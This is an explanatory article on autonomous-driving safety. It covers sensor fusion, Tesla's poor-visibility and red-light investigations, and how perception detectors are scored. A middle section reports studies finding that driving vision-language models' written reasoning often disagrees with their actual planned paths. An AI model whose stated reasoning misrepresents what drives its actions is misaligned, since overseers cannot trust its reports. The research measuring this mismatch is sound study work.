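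These were small academic tasks, such as recognising handwritten characters, and the simulated sensors were flat views of the same three-dimensional digits. A camera and a radar differ much more than those views do, so 0.60 is not an estimate for a real car. Still, a correlation of 0.01 would make joint misses 300 times as frequent as simple multiplication gives.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give physical reasons to expect the errors of different sensors to be nearly independent. Bad weather affects cameras but not radar, while metal objects can cause errors in radar but not in cameras. Fog and heavy rain affect both cameras and lidar, but they expect the camera to miss objects and the lidar to report ones that aren't there. They also argue that in heavy fog the affected subsystems would make the car drive slowly, so an unnecessary emergency stop would do little harm.

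Other faults can affect several sensors at once. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes software faults that freeze or delay sensor data before the car combines it, and calibration faults that shift the apparent positions of objects while every sensor seems to be working normally. Mobileye's separate channels guard against some of these faults, but not against faults in anything they share.

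To show directly that joint misses happen less than once in a billion hours, testers would need the three billion hours of driving that the method is supposed to save. The low figure therefore rests on engineering judgement about how sensors fail. This strongly supports the view that perception limits safety, because even a company with a formal proof for its planner has no comparable proof for its perception.

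### Cameras alone, or cameras with lidar and radar

Waymo and Tesla disagree about how much a car can perceive with cameras alone. In August 2026, Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of onboard software, told Axios, "The AI can only make sense of what it sees," and said that better AI cannot fully make up for inadequate sensing. While training its models, Waymo found that visibility was far better with cameras, lidar and radar together than with any of them removed. According to Waymo, lidar captures three-dimensional shape, cameras read signs and traffic-light colours, and radar measures speed and works through heavy rain, fog and dust.

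Dolgov made a more limited claim in a talk that month, according to an Electrek report quoted in Slashdot's *Waymo CEO Explains Why Camera-Only Self-Driving Falls Short*. He accepted that people drive with their eyes, and called cameras alone a reasonable choice for driver assistance or for roughly matching human performance. His point that safety gains level off too early applied to driverless services. He added that a leaf or a branch can block a camera.

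Waymo has the experience to judge where progress levels off for a car with fewer sensors, but it has also built its business on the more expensive set. Its post gives no crash rates or miss rates for a car with fewer sensors, so outsiders cannot check its judgment. On Cheeky Pint, Dolgov described a camera-only network as orders of magnitude short of driverless operation, but that network also lacked training in simulation, so its weakness may not have been due to the cameras.

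Dolgov's account of the sensors also suggests a limit to Mobileye's multiplication of miss rates. He said "they're not backups to each other," meaning that each contributes something the others lack. Lidar and radar, for example, cannot detect the colour of a traffic light. If the cameras get it wrong, the second channel cannot correct the error, so there is no second miss rate to multiply by. Mobileye runs different algorithms within each channel, which may help, but all the camera algorithms depend on the same view of the light.

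Tesla considers its cameras good enough. Elluswamy's remark that self-driving is not a sensor problem, reported by New India Abroad, is about hardware. Perception could still be the main thing left to improve, because it includes extracting information from camera images.

The rest of Elluswamy's conference talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026), supports this reading. He described a network that takes in video from eight cameras, along with the car's speed, navigation instructions and other data. He estimated the input at about two billion tokens (small units of data), which the network has to reduce to two outputs, steering and acceleration. He said it is very difficult to learn which parts of the input should determine the action, because a network can come to rely on coincidences.

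As evidence that the approach is safe, Elluswamy said Teslas travel at least twice as far between collisions with Full Self-Driving engaged as they do under manual driving. The drivers using Full Self-Driving were supervising it and could brake for objects it missed, so the figure does not show how often the cameras and software fail. Tesla had begun carrying passengers in Austin without a safety monitor that month, but he gave no crash rate for those rides.

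The two companies' claims differ most clearly when the camera image is poor. Better software might find the car ahead when glare only weakens the contrast, but no software can find it in an image where dust hides it completely. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating crashes in these conditions.

### Tesla crashes in poor visibility

In October 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, after four reported crashes in which Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) was in use in poor visibility. FSD is a Level 2 system, so the driver has to watch the road. The investigation centres on a function called degradation detection, which should detect when the cameras can no longer see well enough and warn the driver in time.

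NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed this stage in March 2026, lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, Tesla's FSD failed to recognise common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. The conditions of concern included glare and airborne dust or fog. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of those, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

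Failing to detect a vehicle ahead is a perception error under either convention, and the planner would probably have braked if the vehicle had been detected. The missing alert is a separate failure. The software did not detect how poor its view was, so nothing prompted the planner or the driver to be more cautious. This is a practical problem for the 2017 Mobileye paper's argument about fog, because a car slows down for fog only if something on board detects that the fog is affecting it.

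Tesla began switching from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. It started work on an update to degradation detection on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, though it would not necessarily have prevented them. It probably would not have changed the other six.

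On the day it closed the preliminary evaluation, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, covering about 3.2 million vehicles. In the opening document, it added six more incidents for review and said that gaps in Tesla's data and labelling could have led to under-reporting. According to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, an engineering analysis is typically the step before a recall.

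The investigation was still at this stage on 2 July 2026, when NHTSA sent Tesla *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), with answers due by 12 August. NHTSA asked for all material related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considered relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of using cameras alone. It also asked about "direct photon counting", which Tesla said in April 2025 eliminates the effect of glare. Tesla has to assess whether this technique would have improved detection in each crash. NHTSA also asked why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and whether Tesla intends to file a recall for any of its changes.

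These crashes are good evidence that perception failures still cause serious harm in a widely used system. But NHTSA selected them for poor visibility, so they are weak evidence about how large a share of the harm perception causes. They also don't provide a crash rate, though NHTSA has asked Tesla for its monthly mileage with FSD engaged, which would help to calculate one.

### Red lights and wrong-way lanes

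In October 2025, NHTSA opened a second investigation of the same system, PE25012, with *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025). The investigation concerns failures that look more like behavioural failures than perception failures. Most of the reports describe cars that drove through red lights or entered lanes meant for oncoming traffic. Others describe cars that went straight from a turn-only lane or turned from a lane meant for going straight.

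| | Poor visibility, March 2026 | Traffic violations, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 9 | 58 |
| Crashes | 9 | 14 |
| People injured | 1 | 23 |
| Deaths | 1 | 0 |

The traffic violations led to more crashes and injuries, but the poor-visibility crashes include the only death. Of the 58 traffic-violation incidents, 44 were complaints to NHTSA, while the poor-visibility cases came from the media and from crash reports that companies must file. Because the sources differ, the table does not show which problem is worse per mile, and even a per-mile comparison would not show whether perception or behaviour is worse.

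Different errors can cause a self-driving car to run a red light, for example. The software may mistake red for green, which is a perception error. It may read every colour correctly but match the car's lane with the signal for the lane beside it. This scene-interpretation error is behavioural under the narrow convention and perceptual under the broad one. The software may also make a planning error, registering the right red light but driving on anyway, perhaps because it treats the light like a stop sign.

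The reports do not show whether perception or behaviour was at fault. In six cases, a car drove into an intersection against a red light and crashed, and at least some of the cars had first come to a complete stop. Stopping suggests that the software had detected a reason to stop. It may then have moved the car forward while still detecting the red light, but it may equally have misclassified the light a few seconds later or responded to a green arrow for another lane.

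Several incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests that something about the intersection triggered them. An unusual layout could lead to any of the three errors, though. NHTSA understands that Tesla has since dealt with the problem there, but does not describe what Tesla changed.

Some drivers complained that their car failed to detect and display the correct state of the traffic light. A display that shows green during a red light suggests a perception failure, while a car that drives on with red on its display suggests a planning failure. The evidence for a planning failure is weaker in an end-to-end system, where the steering may not depend on the same output as the display.

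To determine which part of the system caused a red-light crash, investigators need the vehicle's logs of the camera video, the colour the software assigned to each signal, the signal it matched to the car's lane, and the path it was planning at that moment. NHTSA has asked for similar evidence in the poor-visibility case, including annotated video, a recreation of what the display would have shown, and renderings of the planned path.

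## The case that the division itself misleads

If driving software assigns a colour to each traffic signal, the logged colour could help explain a red-light crash. But some networks turn camera images straight into a path without assigning one, and their logs may contain no record of a traffic light.

Such networks are one reason to think perception and behaviour should not be scored separately. Two other reasons apply even to cars with separate modules: what a car needs to perceive depends on where it plans to go, and a good planner can make up for uncertain perception by slowing down. On this view, any figure for perception's share of the remaining risk applies to one pairing of perception system and planner, and may change if engineers replace either.

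### How the plan affects what matters

An error of half a metre in a cyclist's estimated position makes no difference if the car is about to turn off before it reaches her, but the same error could injure her if the car is about to pass her beside a van. A detector's average accuracy counts both errors equally.

*Perception in Plan* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a driving network called VeteranAD, built around this idea. Most end-to-end networks process the whole scene and then plan. VeteranAD starts with 20 rough candidate paths, derived by grouping similar paths from recorded drives. For each candidate, the network gathers information about the road and other road users around the first point on the path, and uses it to adjust that point. It then does the same for each remaining point in order.

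The coupling helped a little. VeteranAD scored 90.2 out of 100 on NAVSIM, a benchmark of recorded scenes in which other traffic does not react. It scored 88.6 when the researchers made it process all the points at once, and 87.5 when they stopped the candidate paths from guiding where it looked. The benefit is less clear in closed-loop simulation. On the Bench2Drive benchmark, VeteranAD completed 34% of routes in time and without a violation, and a competing network completed 35%.

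Zhang and colleagues argue that extracting information from images has become reliable, and that the main difficulty is now connecting that information to the plan. They count this connection as part of perception, though other engineers might call it planning. Their system, VeteranAD, still keeps perception and planning partly separate. It outputs boxes around other road users before it considers any path, so engineers can check whether it located a cyclist.

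Uncertainty also links perception and planning, because the same perception can leave a car in much more danger with one planner than with another. Suppose the software on the invented street gives a 30% chance that a shape ahead is a cyclist, and confirms it only when the gap is 3 metres. A planner that does not respond to anything below 50% is still closing on her at 6 metres per second, so it has to brake hard, at 6² ÷ (2 × 3) = 6 metres per second squared. A planner that had already slowed to 8 metres per second is closing at only 3 metres per second, and needs to brake at 1.5 metres per second squared.

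The 30% may also have been an accurate estimate, if three in ten such shapes turn out to be cyclists. A test that scores every detection as a hit or a miss would not measure that accuracy.

The usual counterfactual test still works here. If the less cautious car hits the cyclist, the crash counts as both a perception failure and a behavioural one. But perception's share of the risk depends on the planner.

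### Networks without a clean boundary

Developers can train an end-to-end network by comparing its path with a good one and adjusting all of its layers to reduce the difference. Dolgov explained on Cheeky Pint that this lets each layer learn whatever matters for the final task, because nobody restricts what the part that processes sensor data can pass to the part that produces the path. For example, a hand-designed list of objects might leave out the cyclist's glance over her shoulder, while a learned representation could keep it. But engineers cannot directly compare the learned representation with the true scene, because it consists of unlabelled numbers.

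The simplest end-to-end driving network outputs only a path. Waymo built a network of this kind, EMMA, for a research paper. Dolgov described the method as retraining a model that produces text from images so that it produces paths instead. If such a network steers towards a cyclist, engineers have the images and the path but no intermediate output to check.

More of the network behind Waymo's robotaxis can be inspected. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes a system that passes learned numbers, called embeddings, between its parts but also outputs objects, their attributes and the layout of the road. One part combines camera, lidar and radar data, and another, a vision-language model, helps with unusual scenes. Both feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and produces the car's path. Because the embeddings also carry information, the path may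 depend on information missing from the list of objects.

A separate validation layer on board then checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. According to Waymo, it acts as a hard backstop if a path risks a collision. This probably raises the share of perception failures among the failures that reach the road. If the network has listed the cyclist but proposes a path through her, the layer should reject it. If the network has missed her, the layer may accept the path unless it can detect her in some other way. Waymo's posts do not give figures for how often the layer steps in, so outsiders cannot tell how large this effect is.

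### Sorting failures by what the model reports

Defenders of the division can reply that engineers need only check the network's output. When a car hits a cyclist, the failure is behavioural if the output showed her in the right place, and a perception failure if it left her out. This method works even without a clean boundary inside the network, as long as the output describes the scene.

Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) sorted failures this way in *VLAN*, a study of accessible navigation, not driving. Their benchmark tests whether a model can adapt a route for different users, such as a person in a wheelchair, a blind pedestrian or a robot. They counted perception as right if the model's text named the correct category of obstacle, and action as right if its planned movements reached the goal without a collision. They tested seven general vision-language models, and the totals match the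 paper's success rates for drone routes.

| Model | Success, right name | Success, wrong name | Failure, right name | Failure, wrong name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 4.8% | 8.5% | 23.3% | 63.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 17.3% | 39.7% | 12.8% | 30.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 28.9% | 33.2% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 26.5% | 37.6% | 12.3% | 23.6% |
| Idefics3-8B | 14.9% | 40.4% | 10.4% | 34.2% |
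| Molmo2-8B | 4.8% | 24.1% | 9.7% | 61.4% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 4.5% | 20.1% | 16.7% | 58.7% |

Naming the obstacle correctly made little difference to success. Qwen2.5-VL-7B succeeded on 57% of routes when it got the name right and on 57% when it got it wrong. Across the seven models, the success rate with a right name ranged from 4 percentage points lower to 7 points higher than with a wrong one. Most of each model's failures came with a wrong name, which seems to point to perception, but this is largely because the models misnamed the obstacle on more than half of all routes. Many of those failures probably had other causes.

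Hu and colleagues call the four groups "operational outcome categories" and do not present them as a full causal breakdown. They point out that a model can name an obstacle correctly and still fail because it misjudged where the obstacle was or what the user needed. But one caption in the paper describes failure after a correct naming as "pure planning failure", which is a stronger claim than their discussion supports.

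In *DrivingBench* (September 2026), Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler tried to identify causes of failure in a real car. Four general vision-language models drove a Toyota Corolla at low speed around a 127-metre course of cones in an empty car park, while a safety driver kept a foot over the brake. The models could request camera images, set the steering, speed and duration of a movement, or stop the car. The car could keep moving while a model worked out its next command. Each model had up to three attempts within one conversation, and the researchers asked the model to reflect after each failure.

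Only one of the 11 attempts succeeded. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49% of the way round on its first attempt and finished on its second. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached 45% at best, while Grok 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never got past the first corner.

Ramabadran and colleagues found that the models misread the cone boundary in eight of the 11 attempts. Both lines of cones were visible, but the models assumed the lane was on the wrong side of the first diagonal line. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, tried to work out the correct side from the colours of the cones.

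The researchers inferred the causes from the last camera image before the final command, the command itself, the model's short reason for it, the video, and the model's later reflection. They did not rerun the failures with the boundary corrected, and they acknowledge that causes can overlap. Grok's second attempt is one of the eight, yet the paper's illustration of it gives delay as the main cause. Grok sent its last command 17 seconds after its last image, and the car rolled 7.4 metres in between.

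The paper classifies the misread boundary as a perception failure, which fits the broad convention. Under the narrow convention, most of the eight cases would be behavioural, because the models detected the cones but placed the lane on the wrong side of them.

The results are weak evidence about robotaxis, because each model had only one trial and probably had no specific training in driving. They are more useful for showing the limits of a model's own account. Before its third attempt, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote that it would ignore the colours and follow the line of cones as its left boundary. It then sent two commands to drive straight ahead and left the course at about the same place as before. Its written plan suggests that it now perceived the course correctly and that the failure was behavioural, but the plan may have had little influence on its commands.

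### Whether the report drove the action

Several benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 measure this mismatch. Most test vision-language-action models, which take in camera images, write a short description of the scene or the intended manoeuvre, and output a path.

*More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) introduced one such benchmark, DriveMind, and concluded that the written reasoning was a plausible by-product that did not cause the plan. In one test, the general-purpose model GPT-4o described the driving situation correctly but planned its path from false information that the researchers had added to the accompanying text.

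In *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 1,000 unusual driving scenarios they had collected. The steering or acceleration that a model described disagreed with its planned path in 50% to 97% of scenarios, depending on the model. For eight of the models, carrying out the written actions gave better driving scores than following the planned path. The other two, both versions of Nvidia's Alpamayo, had the best planned paths in the test, and these scored better than their written actions. Removing the reasoning made little difference to the four models trained for driving.

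That study was open-loop and examined the models' stated plans, so it does not directly test whether their reports of the scene are accurate. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing this in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They digitally erased an object named as a reason for a model's action, then ran the model again. The new text consistently omitted the object. This supports using the reports as evidence of what the model detected, but the model's path did not always match the manoeuvre described in the new text.

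The researchers also checked whether unedited paths went left or right as the text stated. Alpamayo-1.5's path matched its text in only 71 of 155 scenes, which is no better than chance. Part of this may be due to the measure, which used the side on which the path ended, so a car that nudges left on a right-hand bend can still end up to the right. Another model, AutoVLA, matched in 187 of 202 scenes on one dataset, but when the researchers changed the meaning of its text, its path moved at most about a tenth as far as it did when they blanked the cameras. The text and the path may agree because both depend on the same images and driving instructions.

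The written reasoning does have some influence in some models. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) reports that on another benchmark, VLADriveBench, Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning causally shaped its actions, while the reasoning of another model, ORION, did not. Similarly, Manalu and colleagues found that changing the meaning of Alpamayo 1.5's text moved its path 14% to 19% as far as blanking the cameras did, a larger and more consistent effect than in the other models.

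In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) examined Alpamayo-1.5's internal numbers rather than relying on its text. They created pairs of simulated scenes that were identical except for a stationary obstacle in the car's lane. A simple decoder used the internal numbers to identify which scenes contained the obstacle, scoring 0.998 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Yet 58.1% of the planned paths ran into the obstacle.

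The planned speed depended mostly on the car's recent motion. Removing the record of that motion changed the planned forward movement about ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. In another test, the researchers turned a stopped vehicle sideways 8 metres ahead of the car. The share of written accounts that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 metres.

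To test whether the network could brake, Cercola and colleagues supplied the obstacle's exact position and penalised paths that went beyond a safe stopping point, without retraining the network. The share of paths that ran into the obstacle fell to 14.5%, and in all of those cases the obstacle was only 8 metres away. In closed-loop runs in which the car had to brake for a stopped vehicle, collisions fell from 13 in 24 runs to none. The network therefore had information about the obstacle and could produce a braking path, but the information had too little influence on the path.

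The usual counterfactual test classes this as a behavioural failure, because better planning from the same internal information would have prevented it. But an engineer who knew only that supplying the exact position stopped the crashes might have called it a perception failure. Supplying the position changed both the information and how strongly it affected the path. In an end-to-end network, engineers may have no way to correct perception without changing planning, which also complicates replay experiments.

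The obstacles in this study were all simulated. A decoder can also find information in a network that the network does not use. When tested on scenes from a different simulator, the decoder could no longer tell which runs contained the hazard. Reading a network's internal numbers is therefore not yet a reliable substitute for reading its text.

*Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) traces the mismatch to training data whose explanations were written after the fact rather than produced by the mechanism that chose the motion. *Commit2Drive* (2026) proposes requiring the model's path to follow its stated decisions.

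A car's report of what it perceived is better evidence about the cause of a failure when the car has to act on that report. Suppose a modular car's planner receives only a list of objects. If the car hits a cyclist whom the list described correctly, that is strong evidence of a behavioural failure. In a system like Waymo's, the list is still useful evidence if the validation layer uses it to block paths, although the embeddings may also affect the path. A written account that no other part of the system has to follow is much weaker evidence.

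## Testing perception on its own

When a perception system outputs a list of objects, engineers can check that list against the true scene without running a planner. They record a drive, have people label the objects in it, run the detector on the sensor data and count where its output differs from the labels. The test is easy to repeat, but it usually produces an average, which can hide a few dangerous misses.

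### How a detector is scored

*nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) introduced a benchmark that researchers still widely use. It consists of 1,000 20-second scenes from Boston and Singapore, recorded with six cameras, five radars and a lidar. Annotators drew a three-dimensional box around each object in two frames per second.

Scoring begins by matching the detector's boxes to the labelled ones. The older KITTI benchmark requires the two boxes to overlap by a set amount. A pedestrian's box is so small that a slight error in position can leave no overlap at all, so nuScenes uses the distance between the centres of the boxes on the ground. If the limit is 2 metres, a detected cyclist within 2 metres of a labelled cyclist is a true positive. A detected box without a match is a false positive, and a labelled object without a match is a false negative, or miss. Two ratios follow:

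precision = true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives)

recall = true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives)

If a street contains 10 labelled objects and the detector draws 12 boxes, 9 of them correct, its precision is 75% and its recall is 90%.

The detector also gives each box a confidence score, and engineers can discard boxes that score below a cut-off. Raising the cut-off usually removes false positives but adds misses. Average precision summarises this trade-off as the area under the curve of precision against recall. Mean average precision (mAP) averages that figure over ten object classes and four matching distances, from 0.5 to 4 metres.

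The nuScenes detection score (NDS) combines mAP with five errors in the boxes that did match. These are errors in position, size, heading, speed and attributes, such as whether a person is sitting or standing:

NDS = [5 × mAP + the sum of (1 − error) over the five errors] ÷ 10

Any error above 1 counts as 1, so half of the score depends on finding objects and half on describing them accurately.

The highest published score is 78.8 out of 100, with an mAP of 77.9, which *MV2DFusion* (2024) reports for a detector that uses cameras and lidar. This result, from August 2024, combined several models, and it was still the highest in a comparison in *MambaFusion* (February 2026). *MambaFusion* reports 77.2 for its own single model and 76.7 for MV2DFusion's, but the mAP and errors it lists for its own model give only 76.3 by the formula.

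High-scoring detectors may also be too slow for a car. The nuScenes cameras take a new image every 83 milliseconds. In *FastBEVFusion* (2026), the best detector that kept up with them scored 66.8 on the validation scenes. Seven others scored 3 to 8 points higher but took 108 to 537 milliseconds per frame, though the times were measured on different graphics cards.

A score of 78.8 reflects false alarms, inaccurate boxes and a matching distance as strict as half a metre, as well as missed objects, so it does not mean that the detector misses 21% of the objects around the car. Engineers have to look at the individual misses to learn how often the detector would endanger someone.

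### Why a high score can hide danger

Suppose engineers test two detectors on 100,000 frames, recorded at ten frames per second, with one pedestrian in each frame. Detector A misses the pedestrian in 1% of frames, at random. Detector B misses only 0.01%, but those ten frames are consecutive and all show the same pedestrian.

Detector B has the better recall, at 99.99% against Detector A's 99%. But Detector A's 1,000 misses are scattered, and most last a tenth of a second. The chance that it misses ten given frames in a row is 0.01¹⁰, so at ten frames per second, a one-second miss would happen about once in 300 billion years. Detector B misses its pedestrian for a full second, during which a car at 11 metres per second travels 11 metres.

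The difference lies in how strongly one miss predicts the next. If *p* is the overall miss rate and *q* is the chance that a miss follows a miss, then:

chance of missing ten given frames in a row = *p* × *q*⁹

For Detector A, *q* is the same as *p*, 1%. If *q* were 90% with the same overall miss rate, the chance would rise to 0.4%, or about 1 in 260. Recall measures *p* but not *q*. In real traffic, *q* is likely to be high, because dark clothing or an unusual posture that causes a miss in one frame is still there in the next.

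Detectors can miss a vehicle for many seconds in recorded traffic. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a vehicle in the recording car's own lane that a detector called BEVFusion missed for about 16 seconds. In a nuScenes scene, BEVFusion missed a vehicle ahead for 38 labelled frames, or about 19 seconds. The study counts a box more than 2 metres from the object's centre as a miss, so some long misses may be misplaced boxes.

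Misses like these barely change a benchmark score. According to *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026), the nuScenes validation scenes contain roughly 122,000 labelled objects within scoring range, counting an object again in each frame where it is labelled. A detector that misses one pedestrian throughout a 20-second scene misses about 40 of these.

Caesar and colleagues proposed a separate measure for this problem, the longest gap in the detection of each object. This measure can reverse the ranking of two detectors. The camera-only detector MonoDIS scored 38.4 on NDS, far below the 63.3 of the lidar detector Megvii. But MonoDIS had the shortest gaps on average of the three detectors the researchers used to track objects over time, although it lost and recovered objects most often. NDS does not include this measure, and averaging the longest gap over thousands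 of objects makes it much less informative.

### Weighting errors by their effect on driving

A long miss still does no harm if the object is a parked car behind a wall. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, therefore proposed weighting errors by how much they change a planner's output. Their measure is called planning KL divergence, or PKL. Engineers run the same planner twice, once with the labelled objects and once with the detected ones. Each run gives a probability for every position the car might occupy at each moment in the next four seconds. PKL measures how far the second set of probabilities departs from the first:

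PKL = Σ*ₜ* Σ*ₓ* *Pₜ*(*x*) × ln[*Pₜ*(*x*) ÷ *Qₜ*(*x*)]

Here *Pₜ*(*x*) is the probability that the car will be at position *x* at time *t* given the true objects, and *Qₜ*(*x*) is the same probability given the detected objects. The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. A perfect detector scores 0, and higher scores are worse.

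Suppose that, on the street with the van, the planner given the true objects assigns a 90% probability to the car being behind the cyclist in three seconds and 10% to it being alongside her. If the detector misses her, the probabilities swap, and the miss adds 0.9 × ln(0.9 ÷ 0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.9) = 1.76 to the score. Missing a car in a nearby car park adds nothing because the probabilities stay the same.

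However, PKL measures how much an error changes the car's plan, not how much harm it could cause. If the detector reports a cyclist who isn't there, the probabilities swap the other way and the score is again 1.76, although needless braking is usually less dangerous than hitting someone. Most of the Megvii errors with the worst PKL scores involved false objects close to the car. In the worst case, a false detection made the truck ahead seem to be moving backwards, so the planner predicted that the car would stop.

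Philion and colleagues also asked online workers to judge which of two sets of errors was more dangerous in 75 scenes where PKL and NDS disagreed. The workers sided with PKL in 79% of 730 responses, though some comments suggested that not everyone understood the task. This is evidence that PKL matches human intuition better than NDS does, but the workers could not know which errors would have led to a crash.

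Guo, Caesar and colleagues (2020), in *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics*, then applied PKL to every detector submitted to the nuScenes challenge. The ranking mostly agreed with mAP, with a rank correlation of 0.93. Among detectors with an mAP above 0.45, however, the correlation was only 0.47, so the choice of measure would considerably change the order of the best detectors. The table gives their results for three detectors:

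| Detector | mAP, all scenes | mAP, rain | mAP, night | PKL, all scenes | PKL, rain | PKL, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noah (lidar) | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.25 |
| Megvii (lidar) | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.77 | 1.12 | 0.30 |
| MonoDIS (camera) | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 1.79 | 2.52 | 1.22 |

At night, all three detectors had a lower mAP but a better PKL. Guo and colleagues suggest that planning was easier because there were fewer objects at night, especially pedestrians. PKL therefore reflects how demanding the traffic is as well as how good the detector is. The researchers reported medians to limit the influence of outliers, which makes the ranking steadier but also gives little weight to rare, dangerous misses.

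### Which scores predict collisions

A better check is to run the detector in a simulated car and count collisions. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Schreier, Renz and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 lidar detectors this way, each with the same car and planner on 36 routes, and compared their collision counts with their scores on recorded data. Ignoring the sign, the correlation with collisions was 0.91 for the nuScenes detection score (NDS) and 0.90 for average precision, but only 0.77 for a planner-based measure, the average distance between the paths planned from true and detected objects.

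The researchers did not test PKL, but their result weakens the case for relying on planner-based scores alone. The best predictor of collisions was a simpler score, average precision with more weight on objects near the car, which had a correlation of 0.96. The 16 detectors were eight designs at two stages of training, so they probably varied widely in quality. As with PKL and mAP, the correlations might be weaker among the best detectors.

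*Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) proposes a more recent measure that also uses the planner, but examines the costs it calculates as well as its final path. A false object near the car may sharply raise the path's cost without changing the path, an error that has little effect on the PKL score.

*Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure based on geometry instead of a planner. A predicted box scores well if it covers the whole object as seen from the car and does not place the object's near side too far away. Placing the back of a truck 2 metres too far ahead therefore scores worse than placing it 2 metres too close. In simulation, the measure combined with NDS had a correlation of 0.93 with collisions, compared with 0.81 for NDS alone and 0.70 for mAP. The measure's developers ran this comparison themselves.

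Liao and colleagues used a similar geometric measure to train SparseDrive, an end-to-end network, and cut its collision rate by nearly 30%. This suggests that perception errors caused a substantial share of that network's collisions. But training adjusted perception and planning together, so some of the reduction may have come from better planning.

Kaul and colleagues convert each miss into the braking it would require. For two road users at steady speeds, the required deceleration is:

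braking = *v*² ÷ [2 × (gap − *v* × reaction time)]

Here *v* is the closing speed, which is 6 metres per second on the invented street. If the software detects the cyclist only 5 metres ahead and the reaction time is 0.3 seconds, the car needs to brake at 5.6 metres per second squared. Kaul and colleagues call a miss critical if it requires braking of at least 4 metres per second squared.

By Kaul and colleagues' measures, between 65% and 93% of perception errors fell below the chosen thresholds for danger. This supports the view that most errors are harmless, but it does not give a reliable count of the harmful ones. About 90% of the missed cars they rated critical on nuScenes were outside the recording car's path, often in other lanes, because their collision filter did not account for lanes. They recommend the measures for finding cases to investigate, not for certifying safety. *EPSM*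 (2025) scores lane and object detection together, since a lane-detection error can change which objects matter.

### Testing one disturbance at a time

Average scores also mix easy and difficult conditions. A standard for automated driving on limited-access highways, ISO 34502, offers a more systematic approach. ISO (2022) published it as *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems*. It has separate annexes for three groups of critical scenarios:

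| Group | What makes driving difficult | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Something degrades the sensor data or its processing | Low sun shines into a camera |
| Traffic | The road layout and other vehicles' movements create a hazard | A car cuts in with a small gap |
| Vehicle control | A force or surface disturbs the car's motion | A crosswind pushes the car sideways |

The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0* also treats perception disturbances separately from traffic disturbances, and its traffic scenarios include cyclists and pedestrians.

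The groups describe the source of the difficulty, which is not always the part of the software that fails. For example, a car cutting in is a traffic disturbance, but the crash may happen because the detector registers that car late. Fog is a perception disturbance, but the planner could be at fault if it doesn't slow the car down.

Engineers can use a rain test to isolate perception. They place a pedestrian dummy in the lane of a test track and measure its position. They then drive a car towards it at 11 metres per second, many times in dry weather and many times under sprinklers set to several intensities. They keep the lighting and the dummy's clothes the same and allow no other traffic. For each run, they record how far away the dummy was when the detector first found it, and the longest time the detector then went without detecting it.

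The pass mark comes from the distance the car needs to stop. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 4 metres per second squared, that is:

11 × 0.3 + 11² ÷ (2 × 4) = 18.4 metres

A detector that finds the dummy at 30 metres in the dry and 15 metres in heavy rain fails the heavy-rain test. If the planner slowed to 8 metres per second in heavy rain, the car would need only 10.4 metres to stop, and the same detector would pass. The test can measure the detector on its own, but engineers cannot decide whether the detector is good enough without assuming how the planner will behave.

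Recorded data offer a cheaper but less controlled test. Noah's mAP fell from 0.65 over all scenes to 0.56 in rain, but the rainy scenes also had different streets and traffic. *UniDA3D* (2026) avoids this problem by creating artificial rain, haze and night versions of the same nuScenes scenes. *SARFusion* (2026) trains detectors on the original data and tests them on degraded data, which shows how they handle conditions absent from their training. The value of both approaches depends on how closely the artificial conditions resemble real ones. They also test only the chosen disturbances, so a detector that passes in rain could still fail in glare or airborne dust, which were present in the Tesla crashes under investigation.

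### What perception tests cannot show

The accuracy of its labels limits what a perception test can measure. If annotators overlook one pedestrian in 1,000, the test cannot show that a detector misses only one in 10,000. When the detector finds a pedestrian the annotators overlooked, the test counts the detection as a false positive.

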